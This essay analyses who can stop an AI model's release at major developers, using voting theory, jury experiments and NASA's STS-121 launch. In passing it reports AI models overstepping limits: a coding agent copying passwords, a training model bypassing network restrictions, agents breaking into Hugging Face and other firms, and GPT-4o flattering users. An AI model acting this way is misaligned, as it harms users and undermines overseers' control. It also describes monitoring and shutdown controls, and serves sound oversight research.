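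OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* more firmly rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level until further safeguards bring the risk down. Somebody still has to judge what is acceptable, and for that the framework refers readers back to Appendix B. It also gives the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversight of these risks for EU purposes, but does not explain whether they could stop a European release that the leadership in San Francisco wanted.

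The rule is also easier to apply to capability findings than to alignment findings. OpenAI's risk tiers for loss of control mostly describe what a model can do, such as evading monitoring or finishing long projects alone, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. The coding agent needs no exceptional skill to copy a password it comes across, so it could be in the lowest tier even if the alignment reviewer thinks nobody should release it.

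In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by December, so the April 2025 text remains its main public statement of who decides on releases. Under its September guidelines for training, senior leaders receive the safety case and the formal dissent described earlier, but that dissent does not amount to a veto.

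### Stops before the public release

OpenAI's gate before internal use may matter more than its gate before release to outsiders for a model like the coding agent. During internal use, employees can connect a model to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post. A model that steals passwords could do serious damage there even if no customer used it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight, so the staged reviews fill a gap.

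A developer can also stop a model after it has passed a gate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company responded when the long-task model mentioned earlier took unwanted actions during a limited internal trial. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, added monitoring, gave users more control, and then restored limited access. The approval had been wrong, or at least incomplete, and the company could correct it because the model was still in-house.

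At OpenAI, software can stop a model during research without waiting for a decision. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that monitors halt the work if they detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. IT之家 notes that OpenAI put this control in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own off switch. After a model in training bypassed network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

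An emergency stop of this kind is easier to agree on than a refusal to release. It disrupts the company less, since the company can resume within days, and there is little to dispute when a model has broken out of its network. A release decision more often concerns a model that does well on most tests but worries a few people.

The executives who control the work can also keep it stopped for longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that in August OpenAI held back its Astra workloads until they met a new security standard. Amelia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, said staff could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

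Glaese has held both titles only since July, when OpenAI placed its safety department under her after its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, resigned. According to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, chief research officer Mark Chen called the merger vital for giving safety engineers a much earlier say in model development, product design and launch decisions. This is sensible, because a safety engineer who arrives a week before launch can do little except object. But the person who receives the safety department's objections is also responsible for the research they would delay.

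It is less clear what happened to the people who assess the most severe risks. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI kept the post of Head of Preparedness, which gives its account some support but is little evidence of how many people do the work or whom they answer to.

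### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its rules for severe risks. Under the 2025 versions, staff wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether to release it. If they approved a release that needed stronger safeguards, they told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, before going ahead. Because both executives had to approve, the Responsible Scaling Officer had something close to a veto. The policy was much less clear about what would happen if the two disagreed.

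A veto under a policy is weaker if the company can rewrite the policy. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time any model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully keeping this promise. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the 2023 policy, and that the current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. This is true, but the new policy lacked the early-warning tests for ASL-4 that the original promise also covered.

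Semafor reported in February 2026 that version 3 of the policy made a larger change, dropping Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic also wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes this as a sign that the company will prepare one document for the regulator and follow another in practice. That reading is uncharitable, since a legal filing and an internal policy can differ for ordinary reasons. But outsiders now have to consult both documents to find out whether Anthropic must stop a release.

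Some of Anthropic's most cautious decisions came from outside its scaling policy. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review of an early version before letting employees use it widely, because it was worried about damage to its own systems. It later decided against general release, which it said the scaling policy had not required. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Amodei has written that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead.

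A day is very short for an alignment review, since the coding agent's reviewer needed five days. A 24-hour review can still catch a model that misbehaves often, and it establishes that internal use needs its own approval.

### Anthropic's pause and the 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Scripps News reported that the company had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its most advanced lines, Mythos and Fable. The latest of these, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the pause restricts releases, because it is unclear how large an improvement has to be before Anthropic treats a model as new.

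Anthropic has also delayed work before the release stage. It postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Amodei promised to extend the pre-training delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay. The company is using the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and before adopting major changes to its training methods, it now checks whether they are safe and whether models can still be monitored, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

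The most unusual measure is a waiting period at Anthropic. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for 14 days in research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Amodei calls it an experiment and wants the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days.

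Unlike a gate, the wait lets the model through when the time is up unless somebody intervenes. Its main benefit to reviewers is that nobody can shorten their time to make up for a delay elsewhere. Two weeks, or ten working days, is just enough for the coding agent's slowest review, the misuse review, if all three reviews run in parallel. It leaves no time to fix a fault and check the fix. A reviewer who needs longer has to persuade someone to extend the wait, which again raises the question of who decides.

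Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check any of this. Anthropic chose the original training date, announced the delay, and will decide when the work is good enough to resume. It also decides which research counts as safety work. The delay is probably real, since Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The objection about the exemption for safety work is stronger. For example, a team that uses the new model to improve automated code review could plausibly call this a security project, even though it would also speed up work on the next model.

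KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as writing that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely. Thezvi finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. Anthropic could partly address this by naming a person with the power to call the stop and listing the findings that would trigger it.

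### Google DeepMind and Meta

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework require the company to write a safety case once a model reaches a critical capability level, the point at which it could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The model can go on general release only after the appropriate governance body finds the case adequate. The February 2025 version gave three examples of such bodies: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It did not specify which council handles which model, or whether one could block a release that another had approved.

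Even people who study these documents closely have trouble using them to trace a decision. Barrett's group, for example, could not tell whether DeepMind's safety case about scheming had played any part in a deployment decision. Google also discloses little about individual decisions. According to KTVU, Gemini broke into three companies during a test, and Google reported this about four months later, only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

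Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 sets out a response to each risk level but does not name the people who make the decision. Meta stops developing a model if the risk is critical, keeps it inside the company if the risk is high, and may release it with suitable safeguards if the risk is moderate. Internal and external researchers contribute to the assessment, which then goes to "senior-level decision-makers".

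| Developer | Who prepares the findings and advice | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | If nobody objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff write reports, and the Safety Advisory Group recommends | Chief executive or a delegate | The board. Its safety committee can also halt a release | The model still needs a safety review, but the advisory group may not see it |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Staff write reports on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear, apart from the board's general authority | Below a new threshold, existing safeguards are enough |
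| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff write a safety case | An "appropriate" governance body | Unclear | Below a critical capability level, no safety case is needed |
| Meta (2025) | Internal and external researchers | Senior decision-makers | Unclear | Moderate risk permits release |

As the last column shows, the strictest procedure at all four companies starts only when somebody concludes that a model may have crossed a threshold. If the capability reviewer puts the level too low, the case never reaches the people who can stop the release, so nobody has to overrule an objection. OpenAI reduces this risk by treating a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it cannot rule this out. That helps when capability results are uncertain, but does little about bad behavior in a model with ordinary capabilities.

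*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the comparative study quoted earlier on Amazon's rules, found that decision and veto rights were unclear across providers' frameworks. The gaps in the table fit that finding, though some companies may have well-understood internal procedures that they don't publish. Even then, a reviewer cannot point to a public rule when an executive ignores an objection, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company followed its own procedure.

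### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, shows how a decision-maker can hear an objection and still make a mistake. The evaluations and the user trial looked good, but some expert testers had doubts. By its own account, OpenAI considered whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions, decided to launch it, and later called this the wrong decision.

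Only the testers were in a position to notice the flattery, much like the alignment reviewer of the coding agent. The evaluations had no test for it, and people often enjoy being flattered, so a flattering model could be expected to do well in a trial that measured what users liked. The choice looks reasonable if one simply counts two favourable results against one vague worry, but those two results were not evidence about flattery. A decision-maker who asked what each result would have looked like if the model were a flatterer would have given the testers far more weight.

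OpenAI then changed its rules and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the trial results look good. This corrects the mistake about evidence, but the testers still have no veto, because somebody else decides whether their impressions are serious enough to block a launch. In this case OpenAI could at least undo its decision by withdrawing the update, which it could not have done if it had published the model's weights for anyone to download.

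### The Deployment Safety Board

A veto also fails when someone can release the model without seeking approval. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of their models. In 2024 Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, some employees believed that this version contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that the test had included an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

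OpenAI's directors knew little about this at the time. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the *Wall Street Journal*, they learned of the test in India from an employee, not from management. Hagey also reports that chief executive Sam Altman told the directors at a meeting that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. When the director Helen Toner asked for the documents, she found that the board had approved only one.

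These reports rely partly on people who had fallen out with OpenAI, though Microsoft's own correction supports the most important point. The joint board had the right to refuse a release, but Microsoft could start the test without the board because it had a copy of the model and the means to offer it to users.

A technical remedy would be to configure customer-facing servers to run only model versions with signed approvals from the required reviewers. OpenAI's Control Room already works similarly in research, since it acts through shared infrastructure and doesn't rely on each team's cooperation. For releases, the approval would have to name the exact version, or a developer could swap in a retrained coding agent under the old signature. Every company with its own copy of the model would also need the same restriction, which would have been the difficult part with Microsoft.

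### GPT-6.1 Astra

An objection stopped a release in September 2026, when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after the alignment tests described in the previous section. The company had planned to offer the model to the public in October. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by the company's researchers. This leaves open whether the Safety Advisory Group made a formal recommendation, whether the chief executive decided alone, and whether the board's committee played any part.

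The contrast with GPT-4o is encouraging. In both cases the concern was the model's behaviour, and no capability threshold required a stop. OpenAI launched anyway in 2025 but waited in 2026, even though waiting meant giving up a new product in a very competitive market. The promise to block launches over behaviour may have contributed to that decision.

Other explanations are at least as likely, however. The researchers had test results this time, whereas the GPT-4o testers had only an impression. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and a model that proceeds without permission must have looked much worse after that. One stop under intense public attention is weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle a similar objection under less scrutiny. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about a withheld model than about an objection that an executive rejected, so the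 public record probably makes objectors look more successful than they are.

### The case for leaving the decision to executives

One serious reason for developers not to give each reviewer a veto is that the evidence is seldom a clear pass or fail. OpenAI describes its threshold decisions as a holistic judgement that also considers how reliable the tests are, and it warns that passing a test meant to rule out a dangerous capability may not settle whether the model has it. OpenAI also concluded from its July trial that no fixed set of evaluations can predict everything a model will do. If this is right, somebody has to weigh conflicting results, and a reviewer with a narrow remit has seen only some of them.

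After an objection, executives can also move staff, delay a launch, limit a release to a few customers, or pay for a safeguard that makes the model acceptable. These choices can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. A reviewer can ask for such a measure but usually can't provide the computing for it. And if a release goes badly, one chief executive is easier to hold responsible than a dozen reviewers who each had a say.

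Whether executive judgement is better than a reviewer's veto depends on how well the executive can tell good objections from bad ones. Suppose again that 5% of candidates have a hazard that only the alignment reviewer can see. Among 1,000 candidates, this reviewer objects to 35 of the 50 hazardous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. With a veto, all 130 objections stop a release. The uphold rates below are invented, like the reviewers' error rates.

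| Who hears the objection | Correct objections upheld | Mistaken objections upheld | Extra misses | False stops avoided | The veto is better if a miss is worse than a false stop by more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A discerning executive | 90% | 40% | 3.5 | 57 | 16 times |
| An executive under launch pressure | 60% | 25% | 14 | 71 | 5 times |
| An executive who cannot tell them apart | 50% | 50% | 17.5 | 47.5 | 2.7 times |

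The discerning executive works better than the veto when the worst likely outcome is an embarrassing product. But when a hazard could kill many people, even this executive approves too many unsafe releases, because missing the hazard would be far more than 16 times as bad as stopping a safe release. The developers' argument is therefore strongest for faults like GPT-4o's flattery and weakest for the severe risks that their safety frameworks were written to prevent.

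The argument also assumes that the executive wants the right answer for everyone, not just for the company. Amodei himself has written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as thezvi quotes him. He points out that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The delay of Mythos supports him, but the company still decided how much to give up.

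A developer could keep the advantages of executive judgement and reduce the risk by requiring two executives to agree before overriding an objection. Anthropic's 2025 policy did this in effect by requiring two approvals. If both executives are under launch pressure, with the rates in the second row, and judge independently, at least one would uphold 84% of the correct objections and about 44% of the mistaken ones. Extra misses would fall from 14 to 5.6, while the developer would still avoid about 53 false stops. The veto would then be better only if a miss were more than about 9.5 times as bad as a false stop. Most of this gain disappears if the second executive reports to the first, or if both have promised the same launch date to the same customers.

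## How veto power changes what reviewers do

A reviewer who can stop a release alone may hesitate to object, and may search more or less thoroughly than an adviser would. The reviewer may also not be the person the developer would have chosen as an adviser. The earlier comparison between a veto and an executive's judgement leaves out these effects, because it rests on the assumption that reviewers search as hard and object as readily under either arrangement.

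### Approving against one's own evidence

Suppose all three reviewers of the coding agent are looking for the same hazard, and one objection stops the release. The alignment reviewer has found signs of a problem, but they could be a quirk of the test. If either colleague objects, the release stops anyway, so the alignment reviewer's vote matters only when both colleagues approve. *Is Diversity (Un)Biased?*, a study of executive committees, analyzes the same case with three members who must all agree to fund a drug compound. A member deciding between yes and no can ignore every case in which a colleague votes no.

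A reviewer who reasons this way estimates the probability of a hazard given that both colleagues found nothing. With the earlier figures, the reviewer's own finding raises that probability from 5% to about 27%, and two honest approvals lower it to 3.9%. A reviewer who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false stop would object at 27% but approve at 3.9%.

But if everyone approved regardless of what they found, approvals would carry no information and the reviewer's own doubts would matter again. Feddersen and Pesendorfer solved this problem for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Each of their jurors receives one private piece of evidence, equally reliable and independent of the others'. The jurors agree on how much doubt should prevent a conviction, and they vote once, at the same time, without talking. If conviction requires unanimity, they never all vote according to their own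 evidence in equilibrium, because at least one could do better by voting differently. Instead, jurors with evidence of innocence sometimes vote to convict. As the jury grows, the chance of convicting an innocent person does not fall to zero, but it does under rules that require only a fixed share of the votes, such as two thirds.

For the coding agent, let *x* be the share of occasions on which a reviewer who has found signs of a hazard approves anyway. In equilibrium, such a reviewer is indifferent between approving and objecting:

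```
(1/19) × 7 × ((0.3 + 0.7x) / (0.9 + 0.1x))² × 10 = 1
```

The first two terms are the odds of a hazard before any review and the effect of the reviewer's own finding. The squared term is the effect of two colleagues' approvals, and 10 is the relative harm of a miss. The solution is *x* ≈ 0.26. The table compares these strategic reviewers with sincere ones, who always vote according to what they found.

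| Reviewers, any of whom can stop the release | Misses, sincere | False stops, sincere | Misses, strategic | False stops, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 27.1% | 11.2% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 41.0% | 15.6% | 20.3% |
| Very many | 0% | 100% | 21.8% | 19.5% |

Adding strategic reviewers makes the process worse at catching hazards, because each new colleague gives the others another reason to dismiss what they found.

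This behavior can be reasonable. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false stop, the one-objection rule is too strict for three equally skilled reviewers, and their behavior partly corrects it. It becomes harmful when the developer chose the strict rule because it considers a miss 100 times as bad, while the reviewers privately go by ten. The developer's losses per 1,000 candidates, measured in false stops, then rise from about 392 to about 757.

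The effect also depends on reviewers checking for some of the same problems. If only the alignment reviewer can see the password theft, the other reviewers' approvals are no evidence against it, so the alignment reviewer has no reason to discount the finding.

### Jurors who can talk

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model assumes that jurors cannot communicate and that juries cannot deadlock. Peter Coughlan relaxed both assumptions in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997). He found general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium, and showed that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. Communication helps because jurors with similar preferences can take a straw poll and then vote on the pooled evidence. The possibility of a mistrial helps because, if acquittal also requires unanimity, a juror's vote can matter when everyone else wants to acquit as well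 as when everyone else wants to convict. The juror can therefore no longer assume that the others' evidence points to guilt.

A rule that disagreement leads to more testing would give release reviews something like a mistrial. A reviewer with a doubt would then choose between approval and a few more weeks of work, and would have less reason to keep quiet about it.

Coughlan's argument about communication is weaker when reviewers want different things. A reviewer who thinks colleagues are too relaxed may overstate a finding in the discussion, and the colleagues may learn to discount what that reviewer says. Feddersen says in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) that unanimity appears to promote discussion less well than some people had thought.

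Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Groups of three or six people had to guess which of two jars the experimenters had chosen, and each member privately saw one ball that pointed to the right jar 70% of the time. One guess stood for conviction and the other for acquittal, and in some sessions conviction required a unanimous vote. Under that rule, the theory predicts that members whose ball pointed to acquittal will still vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. The actual rates were about 36% and 48%.

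Many participants did vote against their own evidence, although in the larger groups they did so less often than the theory predicts. That difference had a large effect on verdicts. If six people vote to convict against their evidence 65% of the time, the group convicts an innocent defendant about 19% of the time, but at 48% the figure falls to about 7%. Contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction, the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. In sessions with a straw poll, participants mostly revealed what they had seen.

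So a strict rule can give good protection even when some people vote strategically. But Guarnaschelli's participants all earned more when the group was right, while a release reviewer may also worry about a bonus or a colleague's deadline.

### Searching less when others search too

Even reviewers who always report what they find may search less hard when colleagues are looking for the same thing. If all three reviewers can see a hazard and each search finds it 70% of the time, the first search adds 70 percentage points of detection. The second adds 21, because it helps only when the first has failed, and the third adds 6.3. If reviewers think a search is worth the effort only when it adds at least 10 points, a third reviewer who knows that the others are searching will not search. Detection is then 91% instead of 97.3%.

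If reviewers don't know who else is searching, adding more of them can let more hazards through. In equilibrium, three reviewers would each search 89% of the time and together miss 5.4% of hazards. Six would each search only 46% of the time and together miss 9.7%, more than the 9% that two diligent reviewers miss.

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He warned that extra guards can reduce security. They can introduce shared failures, each guard may shirk because others are on duty, and managers who feel safer may take greater risks. He describes what can go wrong but doesn't establish that extra protection usually backfires. A manager can also reduce shirking by checking test logs to see whether a reviewer ran the long sessions.

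Giving each reviewer different hazards to look for is a simpler remedy. When only one reviewer is looking for a hazard, that search adds the full 70 points and is well worth the effort. This strengthens the case for specialists, but a developer that also wants reviewers to catch each other's mistakes by searching for the same hazards will have to monitor or reward that work.

A veto can also increase a reviewer's effort. If an executive upholds only 60% of correct objections, a specialist's search adds 42 points of protection, instead of the 70 it would add with a veto. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) makes the general point that subordinates gather less information when their superiors are more likely to overrule them.

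### Deferring to earlier verdicts

In a sequential review, the last reviewer knows that the others have approved. Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that this knowledge need not make the reviewer more inclined to approve. In a simultaneous vote, a strategic reviewer already assumes that everyone else has approved, because the reviewer's own vote matters only in that case. Reading the two approvals in a sequential review therefore adds no new information. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* notes that sequential voting can thus have the same equilibrium as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's simultaneous vote, with the same wrongful convictions.

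In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch model herding among people who choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices but not the reasons for them. After a few identical choices, it makes sense for the next person to ignore their own evidence and copy. Choices from then on add no new information, so everyone can repeat the first few people's mistake.

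Dekel and Piccione's voters care only about the group's decision, whereas each person in the herding model cares about the result of their own choice. A release reviewer who worries about a personal record is closer to the second case. Suppose the alignment reviewer comes last, after two approvals, and finds signs of a hazard that all three reviewers could have detected. Even then, the chance that the agent is hazardous is 3.9%, so an objection would probably look mistaken. If this reviewer would approve whatever the tests showed, the third approval adds no information. Someone who counts all three approvals as evidence would put the chance of a hazard at 1 in 514, when it is 1 in 172.

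Seeing earlier votes may also make strategic thinking more common. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* suggests that jurors who see several votes go against their own evidence become more aware that their vote could decide the outcome. It is less clear how the first reviewer would reason. In the hierarchical case in *Is Diversity (Un)Biased?*, members consider only earlier approvals, so the first relies on their own evidence alone. A fully strategic first reviewer would also consider that their vote matters only if every later reviewer approves.

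Agreement among reviewers can be less reassuring than it looks. *When Consensus Acquits* examines courts whose judges may have been bribed or pressured. In such courts, a bare majority for conviction can be stronger evidence of guilt than a unanimous vote, because judges who have been bribed or pressured also vote alike. A developer shouldn't block every release that its reviewers all approve, but if three reviewers approve one with several borderline results and a fixed launch date, the developer could reasonably ask someone who hasn't seen their verdicts to repeat a test.

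### Who gets the job

A veto also affects whom the developer appoints. In *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the forum writer Akash recommended giving vetoes to the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the head of its preparedness team. Akash argued that if either believes a model has an unacceptably high chance of causing a catastrophe, that is a good reason not to develop or deploy it, even if the chief executive considers it safe.

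A commenter replied that the veto would influence who got the job. The right comparison is between the person OpenAI would appoint with a veto and the possibly different person it would appoint without one. If the second person has a deeper understanding or is more independent or cautious, OpenAI might do better with someone who spots problems and has to persuade others than with someone who could stop a release but doesn't notice anything wrong.

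An executive can ignore advice from a reviewer without veto power. Thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, worried that OpenAI's structure had no veto points and treated decisions to proceed and to halt the same way. He also observed that if one person decides and another can overrule them, the second is in theory the one deciding. The value of a warning from an adviser below both depends on how often those two people listen.

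With the earlier figures, a careful adviser finds 70% of hazards and an executive under launch pressure upholds 60% of the adviser's correct objections, so 42% of hazards are stopped. A veto holder who objects to every hazard they find stops more if they find over 42%. With a discerning executive, who upholds 90% of correct objections, the adviser stops 63%, so the veto holder has to find more than that. The commenter's argument is therefore strongest at a company that already listens to its advisers. At other companies, a veto can be worth having even for a noticeably weaker reviewer.

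A veto can also help attract capable, independent reviewers, who may refuse a post in which others can ignore their advice. The developer can also let only the board appoint and remove the veto holder, which gives executives who want the launch less opportunity to pick someone agreeable.

### The launch of STS-121

NASA's launch of shuttle mission STS-121 in July 2006 is a well-documented case of a leader proceeding over recorded objections. In 2003, foam from the external fuel tank had struck the shuttle Columbia, which later broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. Another large piece of foam came off on the next mission, in 2005. NASA removed the section that piece came from, but the tank still had 37 foam-covered brackets called ice/frost ramps. Engineers had hoped to redesign these too, but their proposed change did worse than the old design in wind-tunnel tests, according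 to Spaceflight Now. The engineers were divided, and NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, settled the matter in April by announcing that the ramps would fly unchanged, SpaceNews reported.

At the flight readiness review in June, the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both voted against launching. A propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres called the risk unacceptable and warned that a catastrophe could easily happen in the life of the programme, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006). The shuttle programme manager, Wayne Hale, favoured flying a few times with the old ramps but thought the risk too great to accept on his own authority, so he referred the decision to NASA's leaders.

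O'Connor and Scolese wanted the ramps redesigned first. In a joint statement released by NASA (2006), they acknowledged that foam might come off but did not regard it as a threat to the crew's safe return. Harwood (2006), in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*, reported that both men added handwritten notes to the flight certificate to explain that they did not oppose Griffin's decision, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait for rescue on the International Space Station.

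Griffin gave his reasons in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006), where he answered a question about the objections with "Advisors advise." The shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps, and they had caused neither of its two losses, so he did not accept that a catastrophe was "probable". He noted that NASA's models predicted a worse problem than its flight data showed, and took this as a warning that engineers didn't understand the foam well enough and would have to fly to learn more. The shuttle was due to retire in 2010, and NASA needed it to finish the station. Griffin accepted a risk to the programme and said that he would not wish to continue it after another major launch accident. He added that he might have decided differently if the crew had had no refuge.

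Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. This is weak evidence of who was right, because a shuttle with a 1% chance of destruction would still land safely 99% of the time. The flight record that Griffin cited is better evidence. If the ramps destroyed one shuttle in every 16 flights on average, the chance of 114 flights without such a loss would be below 0.1%. But if the rate were one in 100, that chance would be about 32%, and the chance of a loss over another 16 flights would be about 15%. The record also came from tanks that still had the section NASA had just removed, and removing it could have changed the airflow.

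So Griffin may have been right about a few flights, and the propulsion engineers may have been right about the life of the programme. The best way to judge their arguments after the mission was to compare the foam lost with what each side had expected. This was possible because NASA's head of space operations had shown reporters before the launch what foam losses he expected from the ramps.

The case also shows an advantage of advisory objections. Because O'Connor and Scolese could not ground the shuttle, they could vote against the launch as specialists and leave Griffin to weigh the space station and the retirement date. With a veto, either might have felt obliged to weigh those things too and voted to fly. Neither man's statements establish what he would have done. NASA's arrangement also relied on the crew having a refuge, and a developer that publishes a model's weights has nothing comparable.

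### Vetoes, delays and overrides

A developer can choose from several arrangements between pure advice and an absolute veto.

| Design | What happens after an objection | Likely effect on reviewers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute veto | The release stops until the reviewer withdraws the objection | They have good reason to search, but may fear using the veto | Nobody can correct a mistaken objection |
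| Delaying veto | The release waits for a fixed period | They can raise doubts at modest cost | The developer can simply wait |
| Override with written reasons | An executive may proceed after answering the objection in writing | They can speak as specialists, and a record remains | The answer may be a formality |
| Escalation to the board | The directors decide | They can get past an executive who wants to launch | The board may depend on management for its information |

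The case for a delaying veto depends on whether anyone uses the delay to run new tests. Suppose the tests make an executive under launch pressure as good at judging objections as the discerning executive. With the earlier figures, the veto would delay 130 of 1,000 candidates, and the better judgements would prevent 10.5 misses and add about 14 false stops. If each delay is a tenth as bad as a false stop, the delaying veto is worthwhile when a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false stop. If nobody runs new tests, the 130 delays bring no benefit.

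Written reasons work best when the person giving them has to address the evidence. "We considered the concern and judged the risk acceptable" would fit any objection. A company could instead require an executive who overrides the coding agent's alignment reviewer to explain why the password theft won't happen in customers' systems, and to state what observation after release would show that the explanation was wrong. A board member or a later investigator could then check the prediction.

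Each design also needs a default for cases in which nobody decides in time. If the default is to hold, the people who want the release have to arrange the board meeting, whereas a default of releasing leaves that to the reviewer and lets an executive get around the objection by being hard to reach. For severe hazards, a hold is usually the better default because a late release is easier to put right than a catastrophe. But a hold on every change would delay urgent repairs to models already in use, so a reviewer who can block a release should not be able to block a withdrawal or an emergency restriction.

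An absolute veto would be too strict when the likely harm is modest and the developer can reverse the release. In those cases, a delay or an override with stated reasons preserves the reviewer's objection while letting someone correct a mistake.

### When several people hold a veto

Adding vetoes may make it harder to find a release that everyone accepts. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis calls anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo a veto player. A change is possible only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of possible changes but never enlarge it, and the set tends to be smaller when their preferences are further apart.

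The number of vetoes can therefore mislead. A second alignment reviewer with a veto who accepts everything the first accepts would block no additional releases, while a lawyer with a very different standard could block many. Tsebelis also emphasises the agenda setter, who can choose their favourite among the acceptable changes. At an AI company, this is usually the product team that proposes the candidate. Unless reviewers can also propose changes, they can only accept or reject the candidate, and cannot ask for a safer version that everyone would have preferred.

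Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study how to search for an option that every stakeholder accepts when they answer only yes or no. The developer may also mix options, for example by sending 90% of traffic to a powerful model and 10% to a more robust fallback. Each stakeholder gives each option a score from 0 to 1 and accepts a mixture if its average score meets their minimum. Choo and colleagues give this example:

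| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Mixture: 25%, 60%, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

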